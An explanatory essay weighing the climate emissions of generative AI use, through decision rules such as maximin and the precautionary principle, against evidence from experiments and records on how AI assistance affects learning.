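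The most cautious common rule is maximin, which means choosing the option with the best worst case. It is a poor rule for everyday decisions. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an option worth 7 or 6, depending on how things turn out, and another worth 15 or 5. Maximin favours the first option, even if there is a 99% chance that the second will be worth 15.

An alternative is minimax regret. For each option, people work out how much worse it could turn out than the best they could have done in the same circumstances, and choose the option for which this shortfall is smallest. The two rules can conflict. In an example by the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, a lake seems to be dying. Adding a chemical might save it, but it might also be unnecessary or useless, and it would harm animals that drink the water. If the lake's death counts as -12 and the harm to the animals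 as -5, the results are:

| | Chemical works | Lake recovers anyway | Lake dies anyway | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add the chemical | -5 | -5 | -17 | 5 |
| Do nothing | -12 | 0 | -12 | 7 |

Doing nothing is the better choice under maximin, because its worst outcome is -12 rather than -17, but the chemical is better under minimax regret, because its largest regret is 5 rather than 7.

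For someone who only chats with a chatbot, both rules lead to the same choice. Suppose a year of answers is worth $50 to her and does between 2 cents and $1.90 of damage. Using the chatbot has a net benefit of at least $48.10, while abstaining has none, so both rules favour using it. She might multiply the damage by ten because it falls on strangers who haven't agreed to it, but it would still be at most $19. Both rules favour skipping a joke picture that nobody wants, because its benefit is zero. The choice of rule matters only when the possible harm is large compared with the benefit.

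### The precautionary principle

The precautionary principle is a family of rules that call for protective action before anyone has proved a harm. The 1992 Rio Declaration contains a weak version, under which governments should not postpone cost-effective protection against serious or irreversible damage just because the science is incomplete. This means a government can't ignore AI's footprint because nobody has measured it properly, but it doesn't imply that anyone should give up chatbots.

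A group of scientists, officials, lawyers and activists agreed on a stronger version of the precautionary principle at Wingspread in Wisconsin in 1998. They held that when an activity threatens health or the environment, people should take precautions even if scientists haven't fully established cause and effect, and that whoever proposes the activity should bear the burden of proof. A strict reading would require a company to show that a data centre is safe before opening it.

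Sunstein objects in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003) that the strong version of the precautionary principle forbids every option, including doing nothing. Suppose a government bans new data centres because they may worsen climate change. The ban might delay the discovery of a drug or a better battery, which threatens health and the environment, so the principle forbids the ban too. Sunstein thinks the principle seems to offer guidance only because people overlook some of the risks. They mind losses more than missed gains, and they fear unfamiliar hazards more than familiar ones that do more damage. This might explain why someone feels worse about a chatbot question than about a hamburger, though it doesn't show that the worry about AI is mistaken.

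Critics combine these points into a dilemma: the weak version is too obvious to be useful and the strong one contradicts itself. Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, answers with three requirements:

1. Uncertainty must not be a reason for inaction when the threat is serious, so governments should avoid decision rules that missing evidence can paralyse.
2. Any version of the principle has to specify how much evidence it needs, how bad the harm must be and what precaution follows.
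3. The precaution must be proportionate. It must be consistent, which means that the same version doesn't also count against it, and efficient, which means that no cheaper consistent precaution is available.

The first requirement matters because if a regulator may act only after calculating that the benefits exceed the costs, an AI company can prevent regulation by withholding the necessary data.

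The third test, consistency, answers Sunstein's objection. One version of the precautionary principle is "if there is some scientific evidence that an activity will do irreversible harm, ban it". There is some evidence that data centres do such harm, but there may be similar evidence against a ban, if it would stop research that saves lives. The principle would then forbid the ban too, so the ban fails the test. A rule that new data centres must publish their energy use and run on clean power is much more likely to pass, because it carries no comparable risk. Publishing the data is cheaper than buying clean power but doesn't reduce emissions by itself, so it would be the efficient choice only if the aim were to find out how large the problem is.

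A critical review of Steel's *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews warns that his approach may count the same harm two or three times, because he wants caution in the science, in the choice of rule and in the rule itself. This could easily happen with AI. Suppose a researcher reports a worst case ten times the best estimate, and a regulator mistakes it for the best estimate and adds a tenfold safety margin. The final figure is then a hundred times the best estimate, though nobody decided it should be. The review also objects that Steel doesn't define "catastrophe", which matters a great deal for the next proposal.

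### When to prepare for the worst case

Stephen Gardiner, a philosopher who works on climate ethics, thinks maximin is reasonable in special circumstances. He adapts conditions that John Rawls set out for choosing the principles of a just society:

- People have no reliable probabilities.
- They care little about what they could gain beyond the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
- The other options could have unacceptable results.
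- Those results are realistic, not just imaginable.

Insurance is an everyday example. A family pays a small premium it would hardly miss so that a fire won't ruin it financially.

One person's chatbot use doesn't meet these conditions. The user has no exact odds, but her worst case is 10 kilograms of emissions a year, which is not a catastrophe. Those 10 kilograms might trigger a deadly storm, but so might her next car journey or hot meal, and somebody else's emissions might cause the storm anyway. Giving up the chatbot therefore doesn't secure her, or anyone else, against the worst case. The developer's worst case of 1.9 tonnes is more serious, but her use doesn't meet the conditions either, because giving it up wouldn't rule out the storm and she cares a great deal about what she would lose.

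A national programme of data centre construction comes closer to meeting the conditions. Forecasts of demand for 2035 vary widely, and nobody has reliable odds for the most extreme warming, which would be unacceptable. But the IEA expects all the world's data centres to emit about 350 million tonnes of CO2 in 2035, roughly 1% of today's global CO2 emissions, so the world would face nearly the same danger if one country stopped building them. The conditions might justify a broad climate policy that includes data centres, but they don't justify a ban on data centres alone.

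The condition about caring little for gains is also disputed. Sunstein argues that it limits the rule to trivial cases, since fighting climate change costs enormous sums. Gardiner (2010), in *Ethics and climate change*, replies that a loss can be large in dollars and still matter little. He imagines that we could avoid catastrophe and guarantee everyone a decent life by waiting two more years for luxury goods. His reply is good if the precaution delays better AI video by two years, but weaker if it delays medical research. Steel adds that when all of Gardiner's conditions hold, the decision is so easy that most other rules would recommend the same thing, so the conditions give little help with harder cases.

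Steigleder, Graf Keyserlingk and Richter (2024), in *The Argument from Catastrophe in Climate Change*, doubt that real climate policy fits the conditions. Rawls imagined one decision-maker with two clearly defined options, while climate policy involves many governments with options that nobody can fully describe. A strict policy can also backfire if industry moves abroad or angry voters elect a government that does nothing. Likewise, if a country refuses data centres, they may be built in one that burns more coal.

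The conditions fit some local decisions better. A town in a dry region may not know how much water a proposed data centre would use in a drought. Running out of drinking water would be unacceptable, and most residents would lose little if the company built elsewhere or cooled its machines with air. The town therefore has good reason to prepare for the worst case, for example by writing a strict limit on water use during droughts into the permit.

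Stefánsson identifies a further problem for governments that approve projects one at a time. Most defenders of precaution allow some trade-offs, so they have to treat very small increases in the risk of catastrophe as negligible. Suppose a government approves each new data centre because the centre brings some jobs and adds only a negligible risk. It prefers one data centre to none, two to one, and so on up to a thousand. But a thousand together add more than a negligible risk, so it may also prefer none to a thousand, which makes its preferences circular. The government could instead ignore any risk below a fixed level, but Stefánsson shows that it would then have to assess all its projects together, which he considers impossible in practice. A cap on total emissions would avoid some of this difficulty, because the government could decide how much risk to accept before considering any single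 project.

### Does secrecy shift the burden of proof?

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, placing the burden of proof on companies means that they have to meet a set standard of evidence before going ahead, instead of opponents having to meet one to stop them. The standard doesn't have to be certainty that AI is harmless. The case for this is partly about incentives, because a company does better by not looking for harm if its activity counts as safe until somebody proves otherwise. Requiring the company to provide the evidence gives it a reason to collect it.

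This argument is strong in the case of AI because the companies can get the data far more cheaply than anyone else, they profit from the activity, and some firms in the industry have lobbied against disclosure. Until they report their emissions, a regulator could reasonably assume a figure near the top of the plausible range. Toxicologists similarly divide the dose that seems safe for animals by a safety factor, usually 100, before applying it to people.

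The burden of proof determines who must provide the evidence and what to assume in the meantime. It doesn't require users to abstain until the companies publish their data, although some people conclude that it does. For a person who asks 20 questions a day, the pessimistic assumption is 10 kilograms of emissions a year, which she can compare with what she gets from the chatbot. Assuming something far worse would treat the company's failure to provide data as evidence about her emissions. She may also have a burden of proof for her own acts, but the existing evidence is enough to meet it. It isn't enough for a developer who runs agents all day, because her pessimistic assumption is 1.9 tonnes a year.

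When AI providers keep their footprint secret, every user has a reason to demand data. *The environmental impact of ICT in the era of data* (2026) points out that car buyers can look up how much fuel a model uses per 100 kilometres, and suggests asking AI providers for something similar. Users also have a reason to choose the more open of two equally good services. Leaving a service over its secrecy might put some pressure on the company, but only if the company can tell why the customer left.

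It also matters which figures users ask for. The EU makes data centres report power usage effectiveness, the ratio of a building's total electricity use to that of its computers. Onitiu and colleagues warn that this ratio can improve while the environmental burden grows. Suppose a data centre's computers use 100 GWh a year and the whole building uses 136, a ratio of 1.36. The owner triples the number of computers and installs better cooling, which lowers the ratio to 1.2. The building is now more efficient by this measure, but it uses 360 GWh a year, more than two and a half times as much as before.

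### When would better data change the decision?

The value of information is how much better someone can expect to do with it than without it. Information that can't change a decision has no value for that decision.

Suppose a university is choosing between two equally good AI suppliers. One uses electricity that emits 94 grams of CO2e per kilowatt-hour and the other uses gas power that emits 640 grams, but the university doesn't know which is which. If it picks at random, its expected emissions are 367 grams per kilowatt-hour. Garland and Heneghan's model university uses 17,300 kWh a year for AI, so it would emit about 6.3 tonnes a year on average. Knowing which supplier was cleaner would cut that to 1.6 tonnes, an average saving of 4.7 tonnes a year, worth about $900 at $190 a tonne. For a student who asks 20 questions a day, the same information is worth about 13 cents.

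Both figures assume that switching reduces emissions instead of moving other customers onto the dirtier supply. Even then, the student would waste an evening researching suppliers, while the university could justify a day or two of somebody's work. For a government deciding on many terawatt-hours of new demand, the information would be worth millions of times more than to the student. This is the best argument for compulsory disclosure, because one company can produce the data once and every customer and regulator can use them.

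Disclosure is also a precaution that governments can justify on fairly weak evidence. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the economist Alan Randall argues that the more a precaution is likely to teach people about a threat, the less evidence they should need before taking it.

### A break-even test

Someone who doesn't know her exact emissions can still ask how wrong the estimate would have to be to change her mind. One possible benchmark is 90 kilograms a year, which is 1% of the average European's footprint of 9 tonnes. The table compares this benchmark with the best estimate for each of the three example users. The low case combines the most favourable assumptions about energy, training, idle machines and power supply, and the high case combines the least favourable.

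| User | Best estimate (kg a year) | Low and high cases (kg) | Error needed to reach 90 kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 questions a day | 1 | 0.1 to 10 | 90 times too low |
| Mixed use | 26 | 2 to 230 | 3.5 times too low |
| Developer with agents | 200 | 26 to 1,900 | Already 2.2 times over |

The footprint of a person who asks 20 questions a day would stay far below the benchmark even if every doubtful assumption understated it. It would exceed the benchmark only with a safety margin like the toxicologists' factor of 100, which would raise it to 100 kilograms. Even that would cause only $19 of damage at $190 a tonne.

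The mixed user can't be so confident. Even if her energy estimate is exactly right, she would reach 90 kilograms if training doubled the footprint, idle machines added 10% and the data centre ran on gas. Each assumption is plausible, though it would be unlucky for all three to hold.

For the developer, the answer may depend on how much her electricity emits per kilowatt-hour, which she doesn't know. She uses about 495 kWh a year, so she exceeds the benchmark if that rate is above about 180 grams. Google's figure is well below that after counting its clean-power contracts, but its figure for the local grids is well above it. Her provider could settle the question by saying where it runs her requests and what powers them.

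The answer depends on the benchmark chosen. At 0.1% of the European average, or 9 kilograms, the mixed user is over the limit and the person who only chats could just reach it in the worst case. One percent of a two-tonne fair share is 20 kilograms, which the mixed user also exceeds. One percent of an average American's 18 tons is roughly 180 kilograms, which the developer exceeds only slightly. This last result shows a weakness of benchmarks based on current emissions, because people who already emit more are allowed to add more.

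People can use a percentage threshold to decide which activities deserve their attention, but exceeding it doesn't make an activity wrong. At $190 a tonne, 90 kilograms of CO2e does about $17 of damage, which useful work can easily justify.

### Cheap precautions

People can take precautions without first choosing between these rules. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) rejects a single core principle and cites navigation, which relies on a variety of precautionary practices. For AI users too, a few habits are more useful than a general principle, and Steel's test of efficiency suggests starting with those that save the most for the least trouble.

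Agent use is the first thing to cut back on, because one agent task takes about as much energy as 440 short answers. If the mixed user delegates a task once a week instead of once a day, her emissions fall from 26 kilograms a year to about 7, and they would reach the benchmark only if the estimate were 13 times too low. People who need agents every day can set a spending limit, stop a run that isn't making progress, and start a new session for each task so that the model doesn't keep reprocessing an old conversation.

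The next step is to use a less demanding model. In Yang and Armour's tests, a typical model used 2.6 to 4.8 times as much energy as the lowest-energy alternative that scored at least as well. Models with reasoning switched on always scored highest, but for each size of computer, a model without reasoning came within five points of the top score while using a sixth to a quarter of the energy. If the developer could do half her work on a model that uses a quarter of the energy, her emissions would fall from 200 kilograms to about 125. The saving will be smaller if the less demanding model makes mistakes and has to redo work.

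The advice to use a smaller model is only a rough guide, because Yang and Armour found that parameter count predicted energy use even less well than token count did. Turning off reasoning for simple questions is more reliable and also makes the answers faster.

Video deserves some restraint as well. At Bahi's uncertain reference value of 124 Wh, one short video takes as much energy as asking one short question every day for a year. A single image matters little, but large numbers add up. *Environmental Slow AI* (Utz, 2026) cites a survey in which some heavy users of early image generators made 2,000 to 5,000 images a week. At 1.2 Wh per image, that would cause 50 to 125 kilograms of emissions a year, enough for the heaviest users to pass the benchmark.

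Organisations have more options. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* advises them to list every AI service they pay for, estimate emissions from token counts where they can, and ask providers for the energy per token and the region that handles their requests. If they can choose the region, that choice may affect emissions more than any change to their prompts, because the carbon intensity of electricity varies more than fivefold across the United States.

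### Should the software slow people down?

Utz thinks that designers, not users, should make most of these changes. Chatbots are always open, offer to regenerate an answer with one click and appear inside other programs whether or not people want them. Her proposal, presented at a machine learning workshop in July 2026, has five principles:

- **Restraint:** the software treats not using AI as a real option, for example by suggesting a calculator for arithmetic.
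- **Sufficiency:** it gives one sentence or one image when that is enough.
- **Selectivity:** it deletes outputs after a while unless the user chooses to keep them.
- **Material visibility:** it shows the energy or water that a request uses.
- **Friction:** it pauses or asks for confirmation before an expensive operation.

She also suggests testing the first of these by collecting prompts for which an ordinary tool works just as well and counting how often the software declines, recommends the tool or presents not using AI as an option.

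The proposal is a position paper, and Utz hasn't tested whether the changes would save energy. The figures suggest that some would help much more than others. A confirmation before a long agent run or a video could prevent a few hundred watt-hours of waste, while one before every short question would annoy people and save only a third of a watt-hour each time. Deleting old outputs is the hardest to assess because, as Utz acknowledges, researchers have hardly studied the environmental impact of storing them.

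Utz warns of several problems with slow AI, her own idea. Critics of the Slow Food movement complained that it made individual shoppers responsible for problems in the food industry, and slow AI could do the same to users. She replies that her principles bind the people who build the systems. Total use may also keep growing even if each person uses AI more carefully, and companies may adopt the vocabulary without changing what they do. Showing people an environmental cost they can't reduce may only make them feel guilty, and discouraging use could be hardest on people who have no good alternative to AI.

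The warning about guilt applies especially to energy labels. A label reading "0.3 Wh" beside a short answer would mean little to most people and might worry some for no good reason. A label would be more useful beside a choice, such as a button for running the same task with reasoning (5 Wh) or without it (0.5 Wh).

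## What does using AI do to thinking and learning?

Someone who does a task herself instead of asking an AI saves a little electricity and gets some practice. Psychologists call handing a mental task to a tool "cognitive offloading." People did this long before chatbots, with shopping lists and calculators, and most would say the trade was worth it. Generative AI can take over much more, such as planning an argument or finding the mistake in a program.

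Whether offloading work to AI does harm depends partly on whether the person will need the skill later. *Distinguishing performance gains from learning when using generative AI* (2026) separates performance, how well someone does a task, from learning, a lasting change that lets them do it later on their own. A student who uses a chatbot may hand in an excellent essay on the French Revolution and remember almost none of it a week later.

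Researchers often confuse learning with performance. The same paper criticises a meta-analysis, a study that pools the results of other studies, which set out to measure "student learning" in 69 studies but reported a gain in "academic performance". The gain was about 0.7 standard deviations (SD), a unit based on how widely scores are spread. That would move an average student ahead of about three quarters of the class, while a gain of 0.2 SD would move her ahead of 58%. But students who score higher with AI may lose that advantage when they work without it. In another study the paper describes, undergraduates gave classmates better feedback with AI assistance, but the improvement shrank once they lost access to it. The most useful experiments therefore test people without AI after they have used it.

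### Essays and brain recordings

*Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known experiment, but also one of the weakest. It recorded the brain activity of 54 people as they wrote essays. Eighteen used ChatGPT, 18 used a search engine and 18 used no tools, and everyone kept the same method for three sessions. Eighteen people from the ChatGPT and no-tools groups returned for a fourth session and swapped methods. The sessions took place over four months.

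Kosmyna and colleagues recorded brain activity with electrodes on the scalp (EEG) and measured connectivity, which is roughly how well the signal at one electrode predicts the signal at another. ChatGPT users had the weakest connectivity. They also felt the least ownership of their essays and struggled to quote from them. When they later wrote without help, some of their connectivity was still low. The researchers call the possible long-term harm "cognitive debt".

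In a 2026 comment on the study, Stanković, Hirche and colleagues praise it for opening the subject but find serious problems. By their calculation, an experiment with this design needs about 159 people to detect a moderate effect reliably. Kosmyna and colleagues also ran up to 1,000 statistical tests on pairs of electrodes, and their paper doesn't make clear how consistently they corrected for this. Without correction, 1,000 tests at the usual 5% threshold would give about 50 false positives even if the groups' brains worked identically.

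It is also unclear what weak connectivity means. The study counted a connection as significant if it was stronger in one group than in another, so the count doesn't measure how active anyone's brain was. Stanković and colleagues add that lower connectivity may reflect a change of strategy or less motivation. Editing a chatbot's draft is also a different task from composing an essay, so the recordings would likely differ.

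The AI users' trouble quoting their essays has a similar explanation, since people can't easily quote sentences they didn't write. This is a loss if the essay was meant to help them learn, but it doesn't show that their memory got worse. People who used a search engine quoted their essays about as well as people who used no tools, which doesn't fit well with the idea that any help from a tool adds to mental debt.

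Only the fourth session bears on lasting effects. In it, 18 people divided between two conditions wrote on topics they had already written about, and there was no comparison group that kept its original method. The paper also gives contradictory accounts of one of the session's results on quoting. Scientists quoted in Scientific American's *Does Using ChatGPT Change Your Brain Activity?* warned against reading too much into the experiment. The experiment gives a reason to study lasting effects but very little evidence that they exist.

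### Practising mathematics with a chatbot

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) provides much better evidence, from a randomised trial with nearly 1,000 students at a large Turkish high school in autumn 2023. The trial covered about fifty classes in the ninth to eleventh grades, with four 90-minute sessions on about 15% of the term's mathematics, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*.

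One group practised with textbooks and notes. A second used GPT-4 in an ordinary chat window. The third used a version of GPT-4 that gave hints that teachers had prepared, but not the answers. Everyone then took a test without AI.

KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* reports that students with the ordinary chatbot solved 48% more practice problems than the textbook group but scored 17% lower on the test. If the textbook group averaged 60 out of 100, the chatbot group would have averaged about 50. Students with the tutoring version solved 127% more practice problems than the textbook group and did about as well on the test.

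Bastani and colleagues conclude that students used the ordinary chatbot as a "crutch". The tutoring version largely prevented the harm, but the students who used it still learned no more than students with a textbook, even though they had more than doubled their practice scores. A teacher who saw only the practice scores would have ranked both chatbots far above the textbook.

The trial was large and randomised, so it is good evidence that an unrestricted chatbot can reduce learning. But it covered only one subject at one school, and students took the test soon after practising.

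### Programmers learning a new library

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 programmers, most of whom worked professionally or freelance, to learn Trio, a library (a collection of ready-made code) for programs that do several things at once. All of them already knew Python, the programming language Trio is used with, but none had used Trio. Half had an AI assistant that could write the complete solution on request. All participants had up to 35 minutes for two tasks, then took a quiz without AI.

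The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on a 27-point quiz, or about 15 percentage points. Shen and Tamkin report the gap as 17%, and Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works, gives averages of 50% with AI and 67% without. The difference was 0.74 standard deviations, but the sample was so small that the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 1.3. Anthropic sells AI coding tools, so its decision to publish a result that makes them look bad counts in the study's favour.

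The programmers with AI didn't finish significantly faster, partly because some spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant. The gap in scores was widest on debugging. The typical programmer without AI ran into three errors during the tasks, compared with one in the AI group, and Shen and Tamkin suspect that people learned by fixing those errors.

They also watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users by what they had done:

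| Use of the assistant | People | Average time (minutes) | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly fix or check their code | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 | 65% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Had it write the code, then asked about the code | 2 | 24 | 86% |

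The seven who asked only about concepts scored about as well as people without AI. These groups were tiny, and the programmers chose their own approach, so the ones who asked for explanations may simply have been more curious. People who typed out the assistant's code by hand scored about the same as people who pasted it in, which suggests that understanding the code mattered more than spending time on it.

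The set-up may have encouraged participants to delegate. They received a flat $150, were told to finish as fast as they could, and had no further use for Trio. A programmer who will need a library for years has more reason to understand it. On the other hand, Shen and Tamkin expect coding agents, which they didn't test, to reduce learning more than their chat assistant did, because an agent leaves the person with even less to do.

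### Trials in which AI improved learning

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, got the opposite result from an ordinary chatbot. They gave 211 undergraduates at an American college up to 35 minutes to learn about gene editing, carbon capture or blockchain and write an essay on it. One group could use any AI tool, and about 70% of that group did. Everyone then answered five questions without AI. A week later, with no warning, they took a ten-question test and wrote another essay, again without AI.

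On the first test, the control group got 56.3% of the questions right, and the group allowed to use AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher (0.28 standard deviations). A week later, the control group got 50.0% right, and the AI group scored 3.9 points higher (0.21 standard deviations). The later gain just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance and amounts to less than half a question on a ten-question test. Some of the first gain may come from cheating, which was more common in the AI group. Excluding students who admitted to cheating reduces that gain to 0.15 standard deviations. Nobody broke the rules in the second session, so cheating can't directly explain the later gain.

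This result seems to contradict the Turkish trial's, but the students in the American trial had little opportunity to save time. Most worked for the full 35 minutes with or without AI. Those with AI spent less of that time writing and more reading and searching. Outside a laboratory, a student can finish early and do something else, so Contractor and Reyes don't conclude that widespread use of AI will raise learning overall.

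They also pooled 14 other experiments and found an average gain of 0.19 SD, with a margin of error from 0.08 to 0.29. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026), which covers only programming, pooled ten studies of learning and found an average gain of 0.14 SD. The margin of error was −0.18 to 0.47, so the true average could be a loss. Results varied greatly depending on whether students could still use AI during the test.

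Several of the most favourable results come from systems built to teach. *AI-supported virtual laboratory for flipped physics learning* describes a randomised trial in a university physics course, in which students with an AI tutor learned more in less time than students in an active learning class. That is a demanding comparison, since active learning was meant to improve on the ordinary lecture. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* describes an experiment with 274 people, in which those who got mathematics help written by ChatGPT improved by 17%, compared with 1.85% for those who got no help. People who got help written by human tutors improved slightly less than the ChatGPT group, though the difference could be due to chance. These results are encouraging for schools choosing a tutor, but they are limited evidence about the effects of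 a chatbot that will do the homework when asked.

How people use AI probably explains much of the disagreement. Contractor and Reyes read their students' chat logs and found that 61% of the AI users had it explain things, 9% had it do the work and 27% did both. On the test a week later, the students who had asked for explanations scored 0.24 SD above the control group, and those who had handed over the work scored 0.24 SD below it. But only about seven students were in the group that handed over the work, so their result could easily be due to chance.

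Better evidence comes from six experiments reviewed by Contractor and Reyes, in which researchers steered randomly chosen learners towards using the same tool more actively. In four of them, including the Turkish trial, this raised later test scores by 0.13 to 0.78 standard deviations. In one of the other two, written advice got students to paste in fewer questions but didn't improve their exam results. How people use AI therefore matters, but advice alone may not be enough to change what they learn.

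### What students do when nobody is watching

An experiment can't show what students do with their homework, so Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026), in *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, looked for evidence in ten years of records from ALEKS, an online mathematics program with more than four million students a year. Their method relies on some problems being much harder to hand over to a chatbot than others. A student can paste in a word problem and copy back the answer in seconds, but a graph problem requires the student to read a plot and move parts of it on the screen.

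Before ChatGPT, the time students spent on word problems and on graph problems followed similar trends. Over the eleven quarters after its release, time on word problems fell relative to graph problems by 27% for college students, 31% for high school students and 9% for middle school students, with no detectable change for fifth-graders. The gap didn't appear in supervised placement tests, as it should have if students had simply become quicker at word problems.

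Rismanchian and colleagues then looked at about 6,700 answers to randomly chosen questions in supervised placement tests for college mathematics. The odds of a correct answer on word problems fell by 25% relative to graph problems. If 60% of students would otherwise have got a question right, this drop means about 53% did. The margin of error is wide, so the figure in this example could be anywhere from 46% to just under 60%. In unsupervised tests the odds rose by 85%, presumably because students were using AI to answer.

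The main weakness is that nobody recorded who used AI. Four of the five researchers also work for McGraw Hill, which owns ALEKS. Still, AI seems by far the most likely cause, because the change affected mainly one kind of problem, began when ChatGPT appeared and reversed when supervision ended.

Contractor and Reyes describe a study of Chinese secondary students by Strömberg and colleagues. AI users who finished their homework fastest accounted for most of the loss in exam scores, while those who took as long as students without AI scored the same as those students. This fits the result from the American college, where students with AI had the same amount of time to fill as everyone else.

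### Children, beginners and experts

Fifth-graders in the ALEKS records probably changed their habits less because they had less access to chatbots, so the records aren't evidence that AI is safer for younger children. The finding about lost knowledge comes only from college placement tests, and the youngest students in the Turkish trial were in ninth grade. In *AI-supported virtual laboratory for flipped physics learning*, chatbot explanations increased sixth-graders' interest and confidence, but neither measures what they could do afterwards. We can't tell from these experiments whether regular AI use would do lasting harm to a child who is still learning to read or write a paragraph.

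Among adults, experience sometimes helps people learn from using AI. Contractor and Reyes cite an experiment in which patent lawyers used an AI drafting assistant and then worked without it. Only the senior lawyers did better afterwards, probably because they could tell which parts of a draft were good and learn from them, while junior lawyers had less to compare it with.

Among Shen and Tamkin's programmers, however, those without AI scored higher on average at every level of experience, including seven years or more. The two results are compatible if experience with the particular task is what matters, since a veteran programmer is still a beginner at a library she has never used. AI doesn't always leave beginners worse off, either. In another experiment that Contractor and Reyes cite, adults with less education kept some of their improvement when they later worked without AI.

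Someone who uses AI for a task they already know how to do risks getting out of practice rather than failing to learn. An accountant who lets a chatbot draft her emails, for example, may get slower at writing them herself. None of these trials followed people long enough to find out whether this happens.

### Is there evidence of lasting decline?

Most of the evidence is about people failing to learn something when they use AI, rather than losing an ability they already had. Research on lost abilities relies largely on surveys. Shen and Tamkin mention one in which frequent AI use was associated with weaker critical thinking, and another in which office workers reported putting in less mental effort when they used AI. They point out that surveys like these can't establish the cause. People who find critical thinking hard may turn to AI more often, and someone who puts less effort into a routine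 report may be saving it for more worthwhile work.

*PAUSE* (2026), which proposes a tool to help people reflect on their AI use, lists further warning signs. Students who used ChatGPT heavily said they found it increasingly hard to retain knowledge, and novice designers who used an AI image generator produced less varied designs and often copied details from its pictures. The paper also mentions a proposed mechanism, "AI-Chatbot-Induced Cognitive Atrophy", in which people's judgment weakens as they get used to accepting a chatbot's answers. But naming this mechanism doesn't show that it occurs, and the designers' results don't show how well they could work later without the tool.

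People also misjudge what AI does to their learning. In Contractor and Reyes's experiment, students who were not allowed to use AI guessed that it would have raised their score in the second session by 25.5 percentage points, more than six times the real effect. Students who had used AI guessed about right on average, but they rated their knowledge no higher than the other students did, even though they scored better on the first test.

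The longest follow-up in a randomised trial described here is seven weeks. Akgun and Toker (2026), in *Do Gains from Generative AI-Enabled Adaptive Pretesting Persist?*, had undergraduates attempt problems with an AI's help before a lesson, then randomly assigned them to different kinds of later practice. Some had to recall the material at intervals, and others studied with AI as they pleased. Whether the early gains lasted depended on how the practice was organised. Because forgetting after a lesson is normal, even a complete loss of the gains would not have shown that AI had damaged anyone's memory.

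The ALEKS records cover nearly three years in which ChatGPT was available, and they compare different groups of students over time rather than following the same people. They suggest that recent students learned less about word problems before college, but they can't show that any individual student has become worse at mathematics.

### How well measured is the harm?

Researchers have measured the harm to learning more directly than the harm from emissions. They test what a person can do, whereas estimating how emissions harm people starts with electricity use and requires both a climate model and an economic model. A university can also run the learning experiments with a few laptops and student volunteers, without private data from companies.

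The results are harder to apply to other people, though, because AI can either help or harm learning, whereas every AI request causes some emissions and only the amount varies. An average effect of 0.19 SD doesn't describe a student who pastes in her homework, just as Google's figure for the median prompt doesn't describe a developer using agents.

The evidence is strongest for teenagers and young adults who are trying to learn something but let AI do most of the work. They tend to know less when tested soon afterwards without AI, and the loss can be large. Students who ask for explanations and still do the work seem to lose nothing or gain modestly, and in one trial the gain seemed to last at least a week. Few of the experiments cover ordinary use by adults who aren't trying to learn anything.

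Most of the experiments also used old software. The Turkish students used GPT-4, and both the American undergraduates and the programmers used GPT-4o. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a 2026 meta-analysis, found no significant difference in results between the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 versions of ChatGPT, perhaps because coursework rarely needed the better one. But neither version could take over a day's programming, as an agent can now. These experiments therefore provide the least evidence about the people who hand over the most work to AI.

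A user can help fill this gap herself by trying one of her usual tasks without the chatbot once a month to see whether she can still do it. She can't do the same for the gaps in the carbon figures, because she has no way to meter the data centre that runs the chatbot.

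## Which concern should weigh more?

The environmental harm and the damage to a user's own learning both count against using generative AI, so someone who avoids it completely doesn't need to rank them. Ranking them matters for people who use AI but have limited patience for using it carefully, and when avoiding one harm adds to the other. For example, a student who asks a chatbot 20 short questions about the causes of the First World War causes about 2.8 grams of CO2e emissions. If she has it write her 800-word essay instead, she causes about half a gram but probably learns much less.

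### Seven points of comparison

The two harms have no common unit, but their sizes can be roughly compared in money. Suppose the student who handed over her essay would need two hours to learn what writing it would have taught her, and values her time at $10 an hour. Her loss is then worth $20. At $190 a tonne, the half gram of CO2e did about a hundredth of a cent of damage. Her loss would still be the larger harm if the $20 estimate were a thousand times too high. For a developer whose coding agents emit 200 kilograms a year, the damage is $38, but nobody has measured how much skill she loses.

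The two harms differ in how likely they are. A request certainly uses electricity but is very unlikely to hurt anyone, which is why Broome judges emissions by expected harm. A student who hands over work she was supposed to learn from will probably learn less, but this is close to impossible when the task had nothing to teach her.

Tests measure learning more directly than anyone can measure climate damage. However, generative AI helps some users learn and hinders others, while everyone's use of it adds to climate damage.

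**Reversibility.** Much of the CO2 stays in the air for centuries, and nobody can reverse a death in a flood. A company could remove the same amount of CO2, though. At $1,000 a tonne, removing the emissions from 20 questions a day for a year would cost $1. A student can usually learn later what she skipped, but she may not notice the gap until it shows in an exam or a job. Nobody knows whether a late start does lasting harm to young children.

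Emissions harm other people, including many who are poor or not yet born. Lost learning mainly harms the user, but a nurse who let a chatbot do her coursework on drug doses also puts her patients at risk.

The people who bear the environmental costs haven't consented to them, whereas the user has consented to what she is giving up, provided she knows what it is. She may not know. Stephenson and Armstrong describe an experiment in which medical students diagnosed virtual patients. Those who had AI support but no feedback from a lecturer scored lowest and were the most confident.

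A user has more control over how AI affects her learning than over climate change. She can prevent nearly all of the harm to her learning by doing the work herself or asking for an explanation instead of an answer. She can also cut her own emissions, but she can't choose the power station that supplies the data center, and the climate will keep changing whatever she does.

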